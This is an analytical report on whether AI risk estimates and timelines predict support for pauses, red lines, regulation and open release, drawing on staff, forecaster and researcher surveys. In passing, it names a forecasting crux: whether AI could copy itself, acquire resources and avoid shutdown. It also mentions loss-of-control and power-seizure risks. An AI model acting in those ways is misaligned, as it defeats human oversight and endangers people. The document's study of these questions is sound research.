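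Interviewees explained the gap in several ways. One researcher who had left a frontier company said that people inside such companies had seen earlier arguments about the limits of AI proved false. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one said that anyone who talked about an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others said that believers in rapid progress often leave universities for AI companies, and that companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate. Publishing more about unreleased systems might bring the two groups closer together if seeing those systems changes people's minds, but it would do less if people mostly choose employers who already share their views.

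The interviewers also asked about "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Participants were split on whether these are a good idea, but almost all favoured greater transparency, such as making companies report their progress in automating AI research.

Sceptics of red lines mostly doubted that they would work. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may not match the danger it is supposed to prevent, and governments might struggle to check that companies are complying. A limit could also be set so early that it blocks useful work, or so late that it achieves nothing. Someone who thinks the risk is high could still raise any of these objections. In the simple model of a pause, they are doubts about e, the share of the risk that a policy would remove, and about the policy's cost.

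Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Because so many agreed about the danger, the interviews can't show whether people who are more worried are also more likely to support red lines. Field and colleagues compared views on red lines by type of employer, but not by whether each person expected explosive growth. They also used the language model Claude to classify participants' positions, and recruited ten of the 25 through their own networks or other participants' recommendations.

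### What Anthropic's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts of Anthropic's staff with those of the American public. The survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026). Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

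Sacher and colleagues list four key findings, none of which concerns a policy preference. Their sample of 1,334 employees is nevertheless large enough to measure even a weak link between beliefs and policy preferences precisely. A correlation of 0.1 would have a confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.15.

In the survey, both Anthropic's staff and members of the public who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong in each group. So two groups can make very different forecasts about their own work and still relate them to unemployment in much the same way. If policy views worked in the same way, Anthropic's staff and the public would disagree about policy mainly because they expect different things from AI. But of two employees who expect mass unemployment, one might want slower development and the other might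 prefer to keep the current pace and tax AI companies to support people who lose their jobs.

### One request, many reasons

There is more public information about what AI company employees want from government than about how their beliefs relate to what they want. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement Nolan reported on. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control how fast automated AI research advances. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and senior researchers at Google and Meta.

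Their published comments give different reasons for the same request:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted countries and companies to coordinate to slow it down.
- John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish that coordination may be needed. He also wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.
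- Laura Weidinger of Google objected to a race without assurances about safety, governance or the public interest.
- Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wanted time to understand how widespread use of AI changes society.
- Christian Ryan of Anthropic, a foreign national, thought American support was vital for freedom and prosperity in other countries.

Gao clearly wants development to slow down. But Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". People on both sides of that question could sign, because they were requesting only the tools for slowing down. Another researcher, David Krueger, told Nolan that many signatories probably had a general sense of unease with several causes. Only 76 signatories, about 6%, left comments, so the comments can't show how common each reason is.

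The signatures can't show whether beliefs correlate with support for the request, because everyone on the list supported it. Comparing signatories with other employees would solve this, but the published list doesn't include risk estimates or timelines for either group.

A missing signature doesn't show opposition either. An employee might not have seen the statement, might think it too weak, or might not want to take a public position. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a collective work stoppage, notes that even worried researchers might refuse to join one because they could lose their jobs or might doubt that it would make a difference. Foreign staff on some US visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were dismissed. Signing a statement that company leaders have also signed is much less risky than joining a stoppage, and may even please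 an employer.

An anonymous survey could ask a random sample of employees to estimate the risk and say whether they signed. Suppose 10% had signed, their risk estimates averaged 20% against 10% for everyone else, and the standard deviation across all employees was 15 percentage points. The correlation between risk estimates and signing would be only 0.2, and risk estimates would explain 4% of the variance in who signed, even though the signatories' average estimate was twice as high.

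The work stoppage proposal begins with a survey that could measure preferences in more detail. Employees would say whether they would stop working on more capable AI for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier company did the same. Varying the length of the stoppage and how many colleagues must join would show how much an employee's support depends on what rivals do. If the same people also gave risk estimates, analysts could compare employees who see equal danger but want different guarantees about competitors. According to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to verify where respondents work, so those with the most to lose might not take part.

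## Forecasters' risk estimates and policy views

Forecasters are useful for studying how beliefs relate to policy preferences because they state their beliefs with unusual precision. They give probabilities for clearly defined events, explain their reasoning, and often know their answers will be scored. But the organisations that recruit them mostly ask for predictions rather than policy views.

Predicting that a policy will be adopted is different from supporting it, though readers can easily confuse the two. In mid-2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A forecaster who strongly opposes such a restriction could give the same answer as one who strongly supports it.

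### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part and answered 172 questions. Hadshar, who helped write an account of the tournament, describes a four-stage process lasting four months, with incentives for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. The tournament's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), gives these median estimates for the period to 2100:

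| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

The two groups' median risk estimates stayed far apart even after months of argument. But the tournament's main results cover forecasts, not policy preferences, so they can't show whether the more worried group was also more supportive of a pause.

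AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. One result isn't enough to tell which group's extinction estimates are better. Accuracy also matters less for how beliefs relate to policy preferences, since people can base their policy views on a bad forecast as easily as on a good one.

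### What near-term evidence could settle

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, and 0.12% in the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters. Participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates the most. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

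The researchers expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. An invented example shows why the figure can be so small. Suppose the concerned group puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 60% chance that evaluators will find the AI ability in question. Its risk estimate would rise to 22% if they did and fall to 17% if they didn't. The sceptics put the risk at 0.12% and the chance of finding the ability at 20%, and their risk estimate would move to 0.2% if evaluators found it and 0.1% if they didn't. If the true chance of finding it is 40%, the two groups' updated risk estimates will average 19% and 0.14%, so the gap will shrink by about one point on average.

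The gap shrinks in this example only because the groups disagree about what evaluators will find. If both groups gave the finding the same, correct probability, the average gap afterwards would be the same as before. A positive result might bring the groups closer together, but a negative result would then move them apart by enough to cancel this out on average.

The 5% figure covers only one question, and several near-term questions together might close more of the gap, so it doesn't show that long-run outlook explains the other 95%. The groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause a large fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do severe harm and whether the harm would be existential.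 A sceptic who expects the harm to come centuries from now could accept that AI is dangerous and still see no reason to pause this decade.

The researchers set out to explain forecasts and didn't ask which policies the two groups wanted. If they had, the correlation between risk estimates and policy support would probably have been misleadingly high, because they deliberately recruited people from opposite ends of the debate. Suppose the groups were the same size, everyone gave their group's median risk estimate, and thresholds had a standard deviation of a factor of about three. In the simple model of a pause, risk estimates would then explain 83% of the variance in support, compared with 50% when estimates and thresholds vary equally.

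### How answer format changes small probabilities

How a survey asks for probabilities can affect the answers more than who responds. In a 2023 Institute experiment mentioned by Grace and colleagues, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, so the first median was 750,000 times the second. The two versions differed in both the format and the examples, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone.

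A person with a risk threshold of 1% would appear to support a pause if they answered in the first format and oppose it if they answered in the second. Comparing a person's risk estimate with their threshold is therefore unwise unless both came from similar questions.

A question's format, like its wording, changes a correlation only if it shifts some people's answers more than others'. That would happen if an analyst pooled answers from a sample in which half the people used each format. If estimates within each half had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, pooling would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.16.

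Experienced forecasters may be less easily swayed, but they need a format that allows small numbers. The median expert on the Institute's current panel put one risk at 0.08%. A form that accepted only whole percentages would have changed this to 0% or 1%, and 1% is more than 12 times as high.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and surveys it roughly once a month. The panel began with more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first three waves, differences between the four groups of experts were statistically significant in 32 of 408 comparisons, not much more than chance would produce. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation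 in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty.

That uncertainty could affect policy views too. Two forecasters may both think 2050 is the most likely date for AGI, but one may see a 5% chance of it arriving by 2030 and the other 25%. The second has more reason to want precautions now, although a survey that recorded only the most likely date would show the same timeline for both.

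The panel updated its timelines in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

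The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it isn't quite a timeline in the usual sense. Someone who gave the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (half of 80%). Their estimate would reach 50% in about 2057, judging by the median expert's 75% date of 2065. An analyst comparing this panel with other surveys should make the same adjustment for each respondent.

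In the next two waves, the Institute asked about the dangers and benefits of AI under slow and rapid progress to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at most mental and physical work. The table combines the risk estimates with results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. In the table, a catastrophe means AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

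| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

These forecasts approximate several terms in the simple model of a pause. If a policy turned rapid progress into slow progress and changed nothing else, it would cut the risk by 2100 from 10% to 2%, so e, the share of the risk it removes, would be 0.8. It would also delay or prevent large gains in health. But a world with slow progress might differ in other ways. For example, a war or an economic crisis might have slowed progress, and a policy that slowed AI would not reproduce those conditions.

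The Institute's summaries of these waves report no policy preferences, so they can't show how panellists weigh the extra risk of rapid progress against its benefits.

Superforecasters were more worried than experts about at least one kind of harm from AI. They gave a median chance of 70% that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for experts. A superforecaster might therefore oppose a pause meant to prevent extinction but support safety rules for power grids and other infrastructure.

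The panel's greatest advantage is that the same people answer repeatedly. In the nine months to spring 2026, about a quarter of the participants who answered both times changed their forecast of AI's importance by more than one point on a ten-point scale. If the Institute asked about a pause in two waves, analysts could test whether people whose forecasts rose also became more supportive of a pause. Fixed differences between people, such as personality or education, could not explain such a link, though a dramatic news story could still change both answers.

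### The dispute over the scenario question

The Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Critics noticed in late 2025 that the survey had not asked for this probability. It had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. (LEAP is the panel's abbreviation.)

A predicted vote share is different from a probability. A panellist who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, even though she sees no chance that a majority will choose it. Another panellist would also answer 23% if she saw a 46% chance that just over half would choose it and otherwise expected it to get no votes. The predicted share and the probability are the same only if panellists can be expected to vote unanimously.

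The Institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors defended asking about votes, because the Institute can score forecasters against the result even when the question is a matter of judgment. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of panellists will agree.

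Critics also objected that respondents couldn't choose less progress than the slow scenario, which already included a lot, such as AI handling half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day. The author replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so a world with less progress would count as slow, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. *Groupthink*, a newsletter article, similarly calls the scenarios in the Institute's later economics survey too optimistic, though it praises the survey's transparency.

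If panellists understood the question differently from one another, their answers would be a noisy measure of how soon they expect powerful AI, and any correlation with policy views would probably be too low. This problem affects the risk estimates in the table less, because panellists gave an estimate for each scenario assuming it happened.

### Policy support in the economics survey

The Institute's economics survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), did ask forecasters what governments should do. 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public answered its questions between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts were split almost equally between industry and policy. The survey took eight hours on average.

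Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and forecast the economy under each. They estimated how six policies would affect growth and the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They made these estimates twice, once for the future they expected and once assuming rapid progress. Finally, they said whether the US should adopt each policy "with at most minor alterations". The table shows the share who said yes.

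| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | 72% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months | 62% | 56% | 63% | 64% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 35% | 40% | 48% |
| "Manhattan Project" spending 0.4% of GDP a year to speed up AI | 56% | 35% | 21% | 45% |
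| Tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 31% | 42% | 45% | 55% |
| Guaranteed government job paying at least $15 an hour | 14% | 35% | 29% | 57% |

Karger and colleagues asked about support for a basic income only once, without specifying a scenario for AI progress, so the answers can't show whether anyone would want one more if AI progressed rapidly. Some participants wrote that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable, but that is a forecast rather than a preference. Asking each person about their support under both slow and rapid progress would show how much it depends on the pace of AI.

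The six policies don't include a pause, a safety rule or a limit on open release. Support for the Manhattan Project comes closest to measuring how fast respondents want AI to advance. Superforecasters supported the project much less than economists did, and beliefs about timing don't seem to explain the gap, because the two groups gave rapid progress similar chances on average (12.6% and 14.0%). Expected benefits don't explain the differences across all the groups either. AI experts expected the project to add 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, more than the 0.2 to 0.3 points economists expected, but were less likely to support it.

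Karger and colleagues write in their abstract that the forecasts "map onto" different policy preferences across groups, but the evidence for this is weak. Economists and the public made similar forecasts for growth and labour force participation, yet the public was about four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee. Karger and colleagues note that this gap is out of proportion to the difference in forecasts.

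Economists' support also didn't closely follow the effects they predicted. The median economist expected the job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any other policy, but only 14% supported it. The median economist expected higher unemployment benefits to have no effect on participation or growth, but 62% supported them. Karger and colleagues conclude that broader economic and social considerations mainly drive these preferences. Those considerations may include factual beliefs. For example, several economists opposed the job guarantee because they expected it to create unproductive jobs, and evidence could help show whether it would.

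### Disagreement about speed and disagreement about consequences

Karger and colleagues tested a common assumption in arguments about AI, that the main factual disagreement is about how quickly it will improve. They divided the variation in economists' forecasts into differences within a scenario and differences between scenarios, then split each into individual uncertainty and disagreement between people. They treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario.

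| Source of variation | Growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between people within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth was more than 50 times as large as disagreement about which level would arrive. Some of the disagreement about growth may actually be about AI, because two economists could imagine quite different systems when they read the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, since participants' written explanations suggest that they understood the scenarios similarly.

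A survey that measures only timelines could therefore miss most of the factual disagreement that matters for economic policy. Two economists who both expect rapid progress may disagree about basic income because one expects mass unemployment and the other expects new jobs to replace the old ones.

Beliefs about AI's consequences can also give the same person reasons both for and against rapid progress. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% a year by 2030 under rapid progress gave a median forecast of 46.6% for labour force participation in 2050, compared with 58% among the rest. The first group's growth forecasts give them a stronger reason to want rapid progress, but their participation forecasts also give them a stronger reason to fear it. As with timelines, these effects could cancel out and hide the link between people's beliefs and the pace they prefer.

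Karger and colleagues compared the economic forecasts of people who thought rapid progress more or less likely, but didn't compare their support for policies. If the chance respondents gave to rapid progress had a correlation of 0.3 with support for the Manhattan Project, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.50 for the 69 economists and from about −0.02 to 0.57 for the 38 superforecasters. Even a moderate link might therefore not be statistically significant among the superforecasters.

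## Who supports regulation and open release

Karger and colleagues asked only about economic policies. Two surveys of AI researchers cover other policies, including reviewing risky research before publication, sharing trained models, and laws on AI that might have feelings. Both also collected forecasts, but the survey teams tried to explain policy views mainly by gender, education, politics and use of AI.

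### Sharing research in 2019

Zhang and colleagues ran their survey in September and October 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Academics were more likely to reply, making up 80% of respondents but 68% of a sample of non-respondents.

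Each respondent saw three of seven parts of a research project and rated how openly researchers should share them, from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"), with 3 meaning that sharing is encouraged. General descriptions of methods averaged 4.81, code 3.74, training data 3.54 and trained models 3.46. Only 22% thought researchers must always share the trained model, but the average rating was still above 3, so respondents on average leaned towards open release.

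Zhang and colleagues also found that 59% of respondents thought research institutions should review the ethics of publishing work with "some chance of adverse impacts", while 33% disagreed. In the review they described, the work's main authors would discuss the ethics of publishing it for at least an hour and could decide to withhold parts. Someone could support both this review and open release, because most machine learning papers carry little risk.

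A larger majority (68%) wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey defined safety research broadly, to include making algorithms easier to interpret and more robust to unusual inputs.

### What predicted researchers' views

Zhang and colleagues published several regressions that use one attitude to predict another. Each coefficient in the table is the average change in the predicted answer when the predictor rises by one unit. The last column shows the variance explained, estimated from the published spread of answers.

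| Answer predicted | Predictor | Coefficient (standard error) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for safety research | Familiarity with safety research | 0.100 (0.049) | 1% |
| Support for review before publication | Familiarity with safety research | 0.153 (0.045) | 1% |
| Support for review before publication | Priority for safety research | 0.256 (0.086) | 3% |
| How openly to share research | Familiarity with safety research | −0.044 (0.030) | Under 1% |
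| How openly to share research | Priority for safety research | 0.021 (0.041) | Under 1% |
| Support for Google leaving a military AI project | Support for work on lethal autonomous weapons | −0.469 (0.067) | 18% |

Only the two results on review and the one on Google were statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple tests. Including familiarity and priority together hardly changed their coefficients, which became 0.149 and 0.253 for review and −0.044 and 0.022 for openness. Adjusting for gender, education and workplace reduced the coefficient in the first row to 0.086 and changed the one in the last row to −0.441.

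The link between familiarity and support for review is less certain than it looks, because its standard error is about half the size expected from the spread of answers. If the standard error were the expected size, around 0.08, the result would narrowly miss statistical significance.

None of these models includes a timeline or a risk estimate as a predictor, although another part of the survey asked the same people to forecast progress in AI. Outside analysts can't add these predictors because the team promised respondents privacy and did not release individual answers. The two strongest links in the table are each between two preferences, and the one on Google is probably strong largely because both questions are about military AI.

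The results on openness are weak evidence about views on sharing trained models. Each respondent's openness score averaged the three items they happened to see, and only three in seven respondents saw the one about trained models. If respondents who gave safety research a higher priority were less willing to share trained models, with a correlation of −0.3, but no different on methods, code and data, the correlation with the averaged score would be only about −0.07. That is within the margin of error of the correlation the team found.

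Where researchers took their first degree was a better predictor of their support for sharing trained models. Those with a first degree from Asia averaged 4.04, compared with 3.29 for Europe and 3.16 for North America. Region explains about 11% of the variance among these three groups. The gap was one of the largest of many regional gaps, so chance may have exaggerated it. For sharing training data, the three averages ranged only from 3.45 to 3.67. Industry researchers were somewhat less keen than academics to share trained models (3.05 against 3.54), but the team found no significant differences between the two groups.

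Men rated managing AI issues such as surveillance and critical system failures as less important than other respondents did (a coefficient of −0.283 on a scale from 0 to 3), and they gave safety research a lower priority (−0.484 on a scale from −2 to 2). In the regression on AI issues, neither where respondents studied nor their type of workplace made a significant difference. Respondents working outside China rated the issues 0.20 to 0.27 points lower than those working there, but these gaps were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Since 91% of respondents were men, the gender results compare them with only a few dozen women and others.

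### Trust in companies and governments

Trust could affect views on regulation and open release as well as on a pause. For example, a researcher who distrusts companies might want either strict regulation or open models that anyone can inspect.

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal).

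| Organisation | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 |
| An international AI research body similar to CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| Government of the country where they do research | 1.33 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Military of the country where they do research | 0.83 |
| Facebook | 0.58 |
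| Chinese government | 0.38 |

On these figures, a researcher might well support an international agreement on AI but oppose a national law giving the same powers to the US government. The scores are from 2019, though, and much has happened since to change researchers' opinions of OpenAI and governments.

Education was again the main predictor. Researchers with a first degree from the United States scored organisations 0.36 points lower on average than those with one from China. The gap was 0.32 points for first degrees from Europe and 0.40 for those from elsewhere. Gender, workplace and the country where people worked had small, non-significant coefficients, from −0.05 to 0.12.

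Researchers educated in China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than researchers educated in the United States did, and their trust in the two groups of companies differed less. Their fitted scores were 1.29 for Chinese companies and 1.56 for Western ones, compared with 0.46 and 1.16 for US-educated researchers.

Trust is the outcome variable in all these regressions. The team did not report whether people who trusted governments or companies less were more likely to support review or open release. Each person rated only five organisations, so a test of trust in any one of them would have had a small sample of roughly 100 to 130 people.

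### Regulating AI that might have feelings

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked about AI that can experience the world from its own point of view, including feelings such as pleasure and pain. They drew on the list of authors that Grace and colleagues had compiled, and 6.2% of the people their emails reached took part. Among researchers asked how likely such AI was to exist by given dates, the median estimate was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

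Most of the researchers (66%) disagreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience. They were split on regulating it now, with 41% in favour and 40% against. But 78% disagreed that governments should never regulate it, so much of the disagreement may be about when to act.

Different forecasts could explain that disagreement, since researchers who expect conscious AI soon have more reason to want laws now. About 250 researchers answered the question about regulating now, and nearly all of them should also have given a forecast. If the correlation between the two answers were 0.2, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.32.

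In their regressions on individual differences, however, Dreksler and colleagues used five other predictors: age, gender, religiosity, left-right political position and how often people used generative AI. Forecasts appear in these regressions only as an outcome. Among researchers, the results for forecasts and for policies were quite different:

| Predictor | Forecast of subjective experience | Policy views highlighted as significant |
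|---|---|---|
| More frequent AI use | Earlier | More support for developers trying to build such AI |
| Being a woman | No significant link | More support for regulating now, but also for never regulating |
| Greater religiosity | No significant link | More support for governments encouraging development |
| Further right politically | No significant link | None |
| Age | No significant link | None |

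The median date was 2043 among researchers who used AI more than once a day and 2055 among those who used it once every few months. The team warns against taking the regression coefficient for AI use at face value, because a few people gave extremely distant dates.

The policy results could easily be due to chance. The team tested five predictors against 14 statements about governance, risks and benefits, 70 tests in all, without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the links were real, three or four would on average pass the usual significance test. In its text, the team highlights four links for researchers, including the two contradictory ones for women. Each respondent saw only half of the statements and few respondents were women, so a handful of people could have produced both of the results for women.

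Researchers' political views were more closely related to how they would treat such AI than to how they would regulate it. Researchers further to the right were less supportive of protecting its welfare and giving it legal protection, and more supportive of protecting the welfare of businesses. These questions are mostly about who deserves moral concern, and political values may matter more for them than for technical forecasts.

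Researchers' beliefs about danger might also predict which policies they support. In the survey, 46% of researchers agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. Since 66% opposed a ban, at least 12% probably held this belief and also opposed a ban. Support for regulation could also come from concern for the AI itself, a motive that Dreksler and colleagues could not separate from concern for people.

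Tests of whether forecasts predict policy views should account for AI use, because frequent users expected conscious AI sooner and were more likely to want developers to build it.

### What experts think about open release

Views on open release came to matter more in 2023. The weights of Meta's Llama model leaked that March, and in July Meta let anyone download its successor, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Between these two events, GovAI surveyed experts in AGI safety and governance on what AGI labs should do. It invited 92 people, and 51 took part.

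Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, report average agreement of 1.3, on a scale from −2 to 2, with "no unsafe open-sourcing". Seven of the 51 respondents (13.7%) disagreed, one of the highest shares among the 50 statements. But people who agree that labs shouldn't release unsafe models may still disagree about which models are unsafe. The team suspects its statements about how to deploy models were too general to win stronger support.

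The survey asked respondents only for their gender and sector, not for their timelines or risk estimates. AGI lab employees agreed with the 50 practices more than others, with an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. The team found lab employees' differences from the other two groups highly significant, but its test treated every rating as independent even though each person gave up to 50. With 25 lab employees and 13 people in each of the other groups, the differences are much less certain than the test implies.

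Lab employees' support for safety practices may not extend to government involvement. They averaged 0.5 on notifying a state body before deploying a powerful model, compared with 1.0 for respondents in civil society and 1.5 for those in academia. The difference was not significant in this small sample, but it shows why general support for safety practices is a poor measure of support for regulation.

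In a 2025 poll, YouCongress asked whether to ban future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that AI experts were split. Few of GovAI's respondents defended unsafe releases, but GovAI asked what labs should do, not whether to ban models. YouCongress's wording was also broad, since almost any capable model "can be used" for harm, and the two groups of experts may have been very different.

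None of these surveys reports how individual respondents' risk estimates relate to their views on open release. The UCL team asked the same researchers whether AGI is inevitable and whether advanced models should be open-source, so its data could show how views on open release relate to the belief that AGI is inevitable, though not to numerical risk estimates.

### Why risk estimates may predict little about open release

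A pause is mostly a way to reduce risk, but open release can increase some risks and reduce others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the security case against openly releasing the most capable models. Users can remove a model's safeguards after downloading it, its developer can't easily monitor misuse, and later improvements may give it abilities that safety tests missed. A model with expert knowledge of viruses might help an amateur make a biological weapon.

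Supporters argue that openness also makes AI safer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that outsiders can check developers' claims about an open model, and that some research on alignment and on how models work internally needs direct access to the weights. Others see open models as a check on large technology companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so poorer communities may be unable to study or adapt them unless someone publishes the weights.

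Two people with the same risk estimate could therefore reach opposite conclusions about open release. Suppose Clara and Dan both put the total risk of catastrophe at 20%. They agree that open release would raise the risk from misuse by half, cut the risk of losing control of AI by a tenth because more people could do safety research, and cut the risk of a small group seizing power by 30%.

| Cause of catastrophe | Clara, without and with release | Dan, without and with release |
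|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 12% → 18% | 2% → 3% |
| Loss of control | 6% → 5.4% | 6% → 5.4% |
| Seizure of power | 2% → 1.4% | 12% → 8.4% |
| Total | 20% → 24.8% | 20% → 16.8% |

Clara should oppose release and Dan should support it. If both became twice as worried about every cause, each would have a stronger reason for their position. In a sample split about evenly between people like Clara and people like Dan, total risk estimates could be almost uncorrelated with views on open release, even though everyone's view followed from their beliefs about risk.

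The total risk from AI also differs from the risk that one release would add. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge openness by this "marginal" risk, compared with what closed models and other technologies already make possible. A researcher who sees a 30% chance of catastrophe might therefore not object to releasing a model weaker than several already available for download, while one who sees a 2% chance might object to releasing the most capable model.

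Open release is also hard to undo. The same report notes that a developer can't recall every copy of a model or make sure each one gets safety updates. Someone who thinks the risk is low but is very unsure may prefer to wait, since the developer can still release the model later.

People also disagree about whether researchers need the weights. The experts in GovAI's survey generally supported giving independent researchers access to deployed models, with average agreement of 1.2. Schuett and colleagues do not report how many experts thought such access could replace open release. People who think it could will see less benefit in publishing weights, however large they think the risks are.

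A survey could test these explanations by asking for separate estimates of the risks of misuse, loss of control and seizure of power, and then asking about the release of specific models. Views may be fairly similar on the most and least dangerous models. *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes releasing models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, though it accepts that open release has clear benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Risk estimates would probably be better at predicting views on models in between, where people disagree about both the danger and the benefits.

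## Threshold questions and experiments that change beliefs

A correlation between risk estimates and support for a pause could arise because beliefs shape policy views, because policy views shape beliefs, or because a third factor, such as the opinions of close colleagues, shapes both. The three explanations predict different results from an experiment:

| Explanation | If new information raises risk estimates | If new information makes a pause more attractive without affecting the risk of going ahead |
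|---|---|---|
| Beliefs shape policy views | Support for a pause rises | Risk estimates stay the same |
| Policy views shape beliefs | Support stays the same | Risk estimates rise |
| A third factor shapes both | Support stays the same | Risk estimates stay the same |

More than one explanation may be true. How much each contributes matters, because better evidence about AI will reduce disagreement over policy only if beliefs shape policy views.

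Colleagues seem to influence beliefs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes what would most change the minds of 22 people who disagreed about the danger. For both worried and sceptical participants, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their risk estimates by 2030. The Institute thinks participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, but it couldn't rule out that they would simply defer to their peers. If researchers also follow their peers on policy, risk estimates and support for a pause will correlate even if neither affects the other.

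### A survey that asked for thresholds

If someone gives both a risk estimate and a risk threshold, researchers can tell whether the estimate exceeds the threshold, which a correlation can't show.

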